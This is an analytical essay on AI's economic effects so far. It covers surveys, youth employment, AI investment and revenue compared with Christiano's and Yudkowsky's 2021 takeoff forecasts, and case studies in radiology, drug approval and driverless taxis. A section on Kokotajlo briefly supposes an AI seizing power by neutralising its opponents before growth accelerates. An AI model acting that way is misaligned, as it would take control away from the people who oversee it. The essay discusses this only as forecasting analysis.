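Reorganisation seems to be the larger obstacle, although the evidence is indirect. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that benefited most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned their work around it, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues quote their co-author Tara Balakrishnan, who says the limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. This is a consultant's interpretation, and successful companies may find it easier to redesign their work. The experiment with 515 startups is better evidence that redesign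 itself produces gains.

AI has made it easier for organisations to build software instead of buying it. About a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. A company that builds its own tools doesn't have to wait for a supplier to develop them, but it does have to maintain them.

Managers are also less willing to give AI work that requires judgement. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They told some managers, chosen at random, that the work was standardised and clearly structured, and told the others that it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. On a five-point scale, the second group was 0.54 points less willing to use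 AI instead of hiring a junior employee. They also rated human oversight 0.15 points more important.

Two-thirds of the respondents used AI daily or several times a week, so most of these managers were already familiar with it. They may be reluctant because they have judged correctly what AI can do, or for reasons that would remain even if the models improved, such as a belief that someone must be answerable for the work.

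Regulation is harder to see in surveys. McKinsey asks organisations which risks they are working to reduce, including regulatory compliance, but a company can work on compliance without letting it delay its use of AI. Self-reports are also likely to miss obstacles that stop a firm from trying AI at all. A hospital that never considered an AI diagnosis system, because everyone assumed the regulator would refuse it, has no failed project to report. Similarly, a firm that doesn't know what AI could do for it won't report that lack of knowledge as an obstacle.

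### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were changing the economy, employment records might show it before executives noticed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

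They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

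Firms created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. A firm can stop recruiting without reorganising or negotiating redundancies, so an early effect would naturally appear in hiring.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to only about 1 percent of all the jobs in the sample. Young people make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations.

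The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use AI at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second, and the association between automation and employment weakened steadily with workers' age. Rising interest rates or a general slump in office jobs would not obviously produce that pattern.

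Their own checks also give reasons for doubt:

- When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. Education may be hiding another cause, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or it may be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks.
- The exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. A return to normal can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.
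- The gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, with an interval that includes zero, and about 13 points in the ADP data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a similar decline using government records, which aren't limited to firms that use ADP. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

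Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which casts doubt on the view that AI caused the drop. Ten months after the release, only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The survey's narrow question missed some users, and some employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but it is hard to see how so few users could have caused a large drop at once. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), thinks the decline in junior hiring began about six months before the release and suspects that remote work caused it.

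### Remote work and graduate unemployment

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, make the fullest case that remote work has reduced the hiring of beginners. Supervising a new employee is harder at a distance, and the employee learns more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire beginners. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put occupations in the same order. In a study that measures only exposure to AI, an apparent effect of AI may therefore be due to remote work.

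They tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were junior. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above average exposure than in those one standard deviation below. When they included both exposures, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

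Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for remote work reduces their gap only from 18 to 15 points, and that there is also a gap among jobs that people can't do from home. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They think their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's mostly because of the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and advertisements rather than payrolls.

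The dispute is unresolved. Remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, so it doesn't obviously explain a gap that widened from 15 to 19 percent between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But firms could have taken years to discover that they were training beginners badly. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring, and don't rule out large effects of AI on employment.

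Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, according to Fairlie and Wu (2026) in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. The summer rate had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

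Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. Like Lambert and Schindler, they found some evidence of a link with remote work. However, recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7 percent in June, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers, according to New York Fed figures in KERA News (2026).

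This result is compatible with a gap in exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job is not unemployed, but still counts towards the decline in young programmers. AI could therefore be closing off some careers without raising unemployment much. National surveys also have few respondents in each age and occupation group, so they could miss a modest effect.

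A more direct method is to ask people whether they use AI and then follow their pay and hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys of AI use to government employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler. Because this method doesn't infer AI use from a person's occupation, the effects of AI are less likely to be confused with those of remote work. But the two-year mark was in late 2024, before most coding agents were released.

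Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Rost and Stephany cite a Swedish study that found declining employment among young workers in exposed jobs, and a German one that found no statistically significant link after accounting for remote work and the recession. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements for exposed occupations had fallen relative to others since ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. The German managers Rost and Stephany surveyed expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of juniors. The managers also expected to hire fewer experienced workers, contrary to Rost and Stephany's prediction that they would want more of them to supervise the AI.

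### Using AI and building data centres

Christiano based his prediction on national output, which can rise because of AI even if hardly any firms use it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. GDP includes the $10 billion as investment but subtracts the imports, so the project adds $4 billion to GDP that year, even if the computers sit idle. If the company spends the same amount on another data centre the next year, GDP stays at the higher level, but the spending adds nothing more to growth.

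Using AI adds to growth when firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, and this contribution can continue after construction stops. If the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey are right, AI will add a little under 0.3 percent a year to their firms' output. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be about $80 billion a year. An $80 billion increase in spending on domestically made buildings and equipment would add as much to a single year's growth, even if no other business changed how it works.

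Productivity statistics only partly separate the benefits of using AI from the growth of the industry that supplies it. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise because a data centre sells a lot of computing with few staff. Total factor productivity is a better guide to the benefits of use because it subtracts the contribution of the extra equipment. But economists calculate it as what remains after they have estimated the other sources of growth, so errors in those estimates can hide a small gain from AI.

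Baslandze and colleagues find from finance chiefs' answers that the typical firm has bought little new equipment for AI, unlike in earlier waves of technology. Firms mostly rent AI by subscription, while the companies that supply it pay for the chips and buildings. A boom in AI investment could therefore raise GDP while most of the economy kept working much as before.

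## Revenue and investment compared with the predictions of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed such a boom in 2021. Christiano imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, while chipmakers expanded and soaring share prices helped pay for it. Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to stop most of this from reaching GDP, although he supposed the spending itself could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to it. They didn't agree on a bet, but some of their expectations were specific enough to compare with the figures for 2026.

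### What each of them expected

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Trillions of dollars, up from roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research | Rapid growth mainly where AI can make huge profits without effective prohibition |
| Revenue | A few hundred billion dollars a year within easy reach, and probably trillions later | Big jumps likeliest in lightly regulated fields, such as coding and artificial companions |
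| Spread | Gradually rising value in many industries | Bureaucratic obstacles prevent much GDP growth |
| Coding assistants | Perhaps under $10 million a year at first, then doubling every year | No great surprise if they stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two |

Christiano predicted trillions of dollars for the last years before superintelligence, so the figures for 2026 can only show whether AI is on track to reach them. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, because he thinks the dangerous system could be an odd prototype that received little of the money. His example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which cost almost nothing compared with what people were spending on transport. Revenue figures can't refute that view, but they can help test his claim that bureaucracy keeps AI from earning much in most of the economy.

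### Investment

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That amount is also 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, so the total they expect for 2026 is roughly triple the 2024 total. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of five companies at up to $828 billion.

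Gross world product is roughly $111 trillion, so the four companies are spending about two-thirds of 1 percent of it. Google accounts for $195–205 billion of that spending, close to the sum Christiano imagined, though its data centres also run its search engine and serve outside customers. The four companies' total is still short of trillions of dollars a year, but it would pass $1 trillion in 2027 if it kept growing at the same pace.

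Christiano said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Capital spending, a different measure, has grown more steadily than that, and the four companies' lifetime total is now over $2 trillion. A newcomer would find it hard to outspend everyone else on an approach they had all already noticed.

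Christiano also correctly expected investors to pay largely in the hope of future profit. *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026) describes spending that the four companies can no longer cover from their own earnings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article in The Register that reports nearly $1 trillion of computing commitments by Anthropic. That is about 15 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of sales.

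High share prices aren't evidence for either man's view over the other's. When Christiano predicted them, Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had also soared without much effect on housing or steel production. Christiano agreed about steel, because he expected new factories to make computers instead. Investment is stronger evidence. If, as Yudkowsky said, investment grows rapidly mainly when nobody can effectively prohibit the profits, then investors on this scale must expect AI to get past most of the obstacles he listed.

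Investors could be wrong, and they have begun to worry. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard. Low revenue could eventually cut off funding for AI research, but spending has already run far ahead of sales for several years. Slow adoption by customers therefore doesn't slow AI research immediately, and Yudkowsky's scenario depends on that delay.

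### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was a matter of rumour until it applied to sell shares to the public and filed its figures. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, according to a CNBC article that Tsai quotes, which would come to about $68 billion over a full year.

Reports disagree about OpenAI's revenue. At the end of September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in *Scoop* who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the company ended November at an annual rate of about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier. It was also nearly 20 percent below its own projections for the quarter.

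The lower figure fits better with the third-quarter revenue of $10 billion in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also relies on an unnamed source. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would earn $5.8 billion a month. If it earned that much in September, it earned only $4.2 billion in July and August combined, which is less per month than in the second quarter. The two reports may also define revenue differently. For example, one may count contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for.

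OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year and Anthropic's is about $68 billion, for a total of a little under $120 billion, or about 0.1 percent of GWP. The total is approximate because the two companies count revenue differently, and it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI. It is near the bottom of the "few $100B" that Christiano thought AI could reach just by redirecting existing technology budgets, and far below trillions.

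Revenue also leaves out part of what customers gain. Yudkowsky himself said that competition between AI companies could keep their earnings well below the value they produce. But even if customers gained five times what they paid, the gain would be only about half a percent of gross world product.

Yudkowsky was right about coding. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI partly because of its coding tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Christiano's figure for Codex, which he offered only as a rough guess, was far too low. Sales that started below $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would be less than $320 million in 2026. Coding would exceed that if it made up only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Company revenue totals don't test Yudkowsky's other suggestion, artificial companions.

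Growth has not been as smooth as Christiano expected either. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter and by around 47 percent in the third, and OpenAI's rate of sales was then flat for two months. Yudkowsky had proposed that he should win if income from coding tools looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential. However, price cuts can hide steady growth in use, since OpenAI's revenue doesn't change if it halves its prices and customers buy twice as much. The Straits Times mentions aggressive price cuts, and PYMNTS describes a new OpenAI model for invoices and data entry that costs 50 percent less than two other OpenAI models.

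Sales can grow quickly without profits. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million. Some of the revenue may therefore depend on investors being willing to subsidise customers. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is a poor measure of its business, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation.

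Google says that it has more demand for its data centres than it can meet, and its cloud revenue has more than doubled in a year. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. In this part of the market, a shortage of computing limits AI's growth more than reluctant buyers or bureaucracy do. But cloud companies' customers have already decided to buy, so we can't infer anything from their demand about hospitals or builders that never tried to.

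### How long until trillions

OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, and both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. The table shows how long the two companies' combined revenue would take to grow from $120 billion a year to $1 trillion and $10 trillion at several constant rates of growth.

| Growth in revenue | Time to $1 trillion | Time to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter (Anthropic's latest rate) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
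| Tripling every year (roughly OpenAI's past year) | 1.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 50% a year | 5.2 years | 10.9 years |

Revenue of $10 trillion would be 9 percent of today's GWP, so AI would by then be one of the largest parts of the world economy. But the fast rates are unlikely to last. In a forum debate in May 2026, a sceptic noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years of that growth would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times GWP. The sceptic argued that a trend is not evidence without an explanation of why it should continue, and that a bubble or a product that is useful but not transformative could explain the growth so far. An opponent replied that revenue close to the size of the world economy would be strong evidence of transformative AI, and that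 each large increase makes reaching that level more likely.

Even the fastest growth in the table might not be enough to meet Christiano's test. Suppose GWP has grown by 3 percent a year for the past two years and starts its one-year doubling two years from now. To complete a four-year doubling first, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years, which would add roughly $98 trillion to annual output. The two companies' revenue, growing at 47 percent a quarter, would reach $2.6 trillion by then. Christiano's prediction would fail unless AI's benefits were nearly 40 times what customers paid for it. If the one-year doubling started ten years from now instead, the prediction would have much more time to come true.

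### Revenue as evidence

In a later comment, Christiano proposed using revenue as early evidence about the speed of takeoff. He expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If fast takeoff is right, they will earn less, but nobody has said how much less. He suggested a range from $10 million, about what "ten people in a basement" might earn, to $10 trillion.

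That range covers six factors of ten. Suppose somebody who believes in fast takeoff thinks revenue is equally likely to peak in any of them. Once revenue passes $1 billion, which Christiano guessed it would do in about 2023, two of the six are ruled out. Revenue had only a 4/6 chance of getting that far under fast takeoff but was practically certain to under slow takeoff, so the odds of slow takeoff should rise by a factor of 1/(4/6), or 1.5. At $100 billion, four of the six are ruled out, and the odds should have tripled. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has now passed that mark, so a person who started at even odds should think slow takeoff about three times as likely as fast.

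The critic who answered Christiano rejected the starting assumption. He thought superintelligence would need a different kind of AI from language models, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about language model revenue, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He added that AI revenue of $1 billion had been predictable for decades, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff does imply something about revenue, because if language models transform the world before the other kind of AI exists, the takeoff was slow. He allowed that a critic might put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but asked what could make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

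Christiano makes the stronger case on whether fast takeoff limits revenue, but the factor of three depends on an arbitrary range. Someone who believed in fast takeoff and always gave revenue above $100 billion a 50 percent chance should only double their odds of slow takeoff. Yudkowsky's view was close to this. In 2021 he thought that artificial companions alone could be a $100 billion industry within ten years, so revenue of about that size from AI in general should not have surprised him much.

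Christiano also admitted that his method is one-sided, because no revenue figure before superintelligence could count in favour of fast takeoff. Revenue is more informative when compared with what AI can do. If models improve greatly but revenue grows little, something other than capability is limiting revenue.

### The forum debate of 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely have made this comparison in forum discussions since 2025. One argued that year that Christiano should be more surprised than Yudkowsky, because AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, without much larger economic effects. Investment and share prices were soaring, the commenter said, but because of speculation rather than revenue "in the trillions".

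In a 2026 post, one writer made the case more strongly, claiming that many people in 2021, if shown the coding agents that anyone can now buy, would be surprised at how little had changed. The writer called this a win for Yudkowsky's worldview over Christiano's and expected things to look fairly normal for most people "until they very suddenly don't".

One respondent disagreed about the scale, estimating that AI companies' revenue was about 0.4 percent of American GDP and tripling every year, and arguing that Yudkowsky's view implied much less. The respondent acknowledged that Christiano seemed to have expected revenue of more than $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world, which now looked unlikely. But the respondent thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion by then, which would be closer to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale, where each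 tenfold increase counts equally.

Comparing the predictions on a logarithmic scale requires a total revenue figure for Yudkowsky, who never gave one. If his view implied $10 billion and Christiano's implied $10 trillion, the logarithmic midpoint would be about $316 billion. Revenue of $120 billion would then be closer to Yudkowsky's figure, while $1 trillion would be closer to Christiano's. If Yudkowsky's figure were $100 billion instead, the midpoint would be $1 trillion, and today's revenue would be almost exactly what he expected. The claim that Christiano wins on a logarithmic scale is therefore a forecast about the next few years, and it depends on assuming a low figure for Yudkowsky.

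The original poster replied that 0.4 percent of GDP was a lot of money but surprisingly little for models this capable. Yudkowsky had won a bet with Christiano on whether AI would earn Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano had said beforehand that losing might raise his estimated probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that social facts and engineering effort limit the pace of takeoff more than smooth improvement in models does.

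Christiano seems to have changed his mind. Another participant reported in 2026 that he had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own GWP test, at only 40 percent. This is a second-hand account of a conversation, and the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that he believes more in friction. He could instead expect faster AI progress, which would leave less time for growth to build up.

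Both sides agree that AI's effects lag behind its abilities, but regulation and inertia may not be the cause. Unreliability could also explain the lag, since a model can win mathematics medals and still make too many mistakes to run a payroll. The debate therefore supports Yudkowsky's prediction that the world would look normal until late more than it supports his explanation.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

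Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster whose essay against GDP as a metric gave European conquest as a precedent, thinks economic output is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That might happen when an AI seizes power, or years earlier because of weaker systems.

Faster economic growth and the point of no return both result from advances in AI, but they may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. Suppose companies develop an AI this year that could speed up the world economy, but it takes five years to spread widely enough to do so. Two years from now, somebody builds an AI that could take over, and it needs only one year because it has to neutralise its opponents rather than win customers. The point of no return then comes in year three and faster growth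 in year five, even though the useful AI came first. Different delays could reverse the order. Kokotajlo argues that nobody should assume the two will arrive together, and he thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He reasoned that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier inventions, so people could deploy each system and feel its effects in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which supports part of this argument, but economic output has not yet accelerated with them.

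Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by five features of the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how aware people are of the risk, whether several groups hold comparable power, and how strange the world has become. These features overlap heavily with the condition on kind, which is about power, rivals and governments rather than output.

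Judged that way, flat output gives the friction reply much less support. OpenAI slipped behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 and then regained momentum with competitive new models, according to The Straits Times. Google is spending about $200 billion a year on data centres and other equipment. A group planning a pivotal act would face at least two rivals with the money to stay close, even though AI revenue is only about a thousandth of gross world product. However, we can't tell from the market whether one of these companies has a much better unreleased model.

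A large market does not spread control widely. After Anthropic's shares go on sale, its seven founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board, so thousands of investors could fund the first superintelligence without having any say in what it does.

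## Case reports from medicine, driving, law and construction

We can learn little from revenue figures about trades that the law closes to AI, which Yudkowsky thinks make up most of the economy. One test is to look at the histories of individual trades, which show how long people waited for permission to use a technology that already worked.

### Dourado's argument

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. American productivity has grown slowly throughout the smartphone era, even though computers have transformed how people work. Dourado argues that this is because rules and politics hold back the biggest sectors, and that more intelligence doesn't remove those constraints.

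In large cities, land-use policy drives the cost of housing. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a mine or a power line faces years of paperwork, opposition and lawsuits. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years when Dourado wrote. The Biden administration had opposed removing even one person from a cargo train's crew. The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he calls industry dysfunction. He was sure AI would disrupt the media, where nobody needs a permit, but the media make up perhaps 2 percent of world output.

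Closed sectors would make Christiano's test harder to pass, though not impossible. If half of the world economy could not grow, the other half would have to triple in four years for total output to double. That requires growth of about 32 percent a year, compared with 19 percent if the whole economy could grow, ignoring any bottlenecks between the two halves.

One objection is that countries would drop these rules once they saw themselves falling behind others growing 20 or 30 percent a year. But some country has to reach 20 percent first, under its current rules. In the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, one commenter thinks AI could eventually give well-governed countries enough of an advantage to force the rest to loosen their rules. The commenter concedes that better regulation gives no country such an advantage today, and that the United States and China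 may be too big to worry about smaller rivals.

Another commenter suggests that the chip industry could produce fast growth even if every sector on Dourado's list stagnated. The commenter estimates that chips would become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if the industry grew by 30 percent a year, or around 2030 if it doubled every year. It would take that long because the industry starts small. An industry growing by 30 percent a year adds three percentage points to national growth only once it makes up a tenth of the economy. A third participant concluded from Dourado's essay that AI had become less likely to disrupt the economy before it becomes dangerous, but no less likely to become dangerous.

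### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. A year later, an AI model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet in 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast, which he has since withdrawn.

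Mousa thinks the models are part of the reason, because they do worse in hospitals than on tests. Their performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply their training data. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. It took up 36 percent of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals, although one of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans.

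The law also slows deployment. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, requires makers of software that assists a doctor to show only that it matches products already on sale. Makers of software that works alone must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't handle, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. A retrained model needs new approval, so the faster AI improves, the further hospitals fall behind the best version.

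The FDA has let a few products work without a doctor, including IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. But insurers' contracts now often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, so the maker of IDx-DR promises to pay for the product's errors itself. Hospitals may therefore find a product too risky to use even after the FDA has approved it.

An earlier episode explains some of the caution. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and in 2001 the public insurer Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra per screening mammogram to use it. By 2010 the payments had led radiologists to use it on about 74 percent of mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics that had adopted the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare ended the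 bonus in 2018.

*MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a vendor's finding that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widespread. The vendor also found that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more scans rather than to replace staff. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the FDA had approved 1,357 AI medical devices by early 2026, 1,041 of them for radiology.

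Doctors disagree about how much the law is now holding back AI in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, who thinks AI could replace a great many radiologists immediately. The article says AI isn't ready to do so at scale, though roughly half of American radiologists use it in some way. In May, Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reported that AI was not yet easing radiologists' workloads, partly because new algorithms need so much checking. In June, the FDA gave Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports a designation meant to speed up access to it, but clinicians keep final approval of the reports (Aidoc, 2026).

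A regulator in Europe has gone further and let AI do a doctor's work. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU certificate that lets its AI report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist must read every scan that the AI doesn't class as clearly normal. Vara says that a monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if the AI's performance drifts, and that clinics may use the AI only if their country's guidelines allow it.

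Constantin points out that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the AI. The study followed about 460,000 women in Germany between 2021 and 2023. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?* reports that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and that the AI classed 59.4 percent of mammograms as normal. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. If the AI alone cleared 59 of every 100 mammograms and one radiologist read each of the others, 100 women would need 41 human readings instead of 200. The saving would be smaller if Vara set a stricter threshold for unsupervised use, or if programmes kept two readers for the remaining scans.

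Even a large saving in radiologists' time might not reduce their number. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans within a year. Mousa says no radiologist lost a job because of the switch. In the United States, imaging per insured patient was 60 percent higher in 2008 than in 2000, because faster results gave doctors reasons to order more. Record hiring is therefore poor evidence that the law has kept AI out of radiology. Waiting times are a better guide. A study cited by Aidoc found that the wait for an outpatient scan to be read more than doubled between 2014 and 2023.

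### Drug approval

Dourado thought AI could help medicine most by making drugs cheaper to bring to market, since a pill that replaces an operation saves the time of highly trained specialists. By 2023 AI could predict the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers find promising drugs, and nobody needs a licence to make those predictions. But every drug still has to go through trials in people, which is also the bottleneck in Yudkowsky's vaccine example.

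AI might achieve more by choosing better drug candidates. Suppose trials and approval take eight years, and AI raises the share of drugs that succeed from one in ten to five in ten. The same number of trials would then yield five times as many drugs, but the first would still take eight years to arrive. Patients would see some benefit during a ten-year takeoff but none during a three-year one.

Regulators cause only part of this delay. A trial that measures survival after five years takes five years under any law. But Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020 and the FDA authorised emergency use that December, so the wait can be less than a year when a disease is common and officials are frightened of it. One LessWrong commenter recalls a prediction that patients would demand access from the FDA once AI designed a cure for obesity. Dourado quotes an engineer with close experience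 of trials who thinks the industry could take decades to become more efficient.

### Driverless taxis

Regulators have been much quicker to approve self-driving cars than in Yudkowsky's imagined example. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In August 2023 a California regulator let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and a little over 500 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The three-year wait for permission therefore did not keep San Francisco's fleet smaller than Phoenix's.

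Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*), doubling about every seven months. Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an hour, according to the same article, so it matches Waymo's weekly total in less than half an hour. In September 2026 Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

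In the United States, permission to run driverless cars depends on the city or state. In Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next* (2025), Mawakana said that Waymo could simply turn up and launch in some cities, while Washington, D.C. would need more groundwork. Tesla runs a robotaxi service in Austin, but in March 2026 it lacked the permits for full autonomy in California.

In cities that already allow driverless taxis, the supply of cars now seems to limit growth more than the law does. Waymo had 4,000 cars in 15 cities in October and planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. In November, InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* still put the fleet at around 4,000, so Waymo would have to double it within weeks to meet its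 first target. Even with 20,000 cars, each as busy as in March, Waymo would provide as many rides in a week as Uber does in about three hours.

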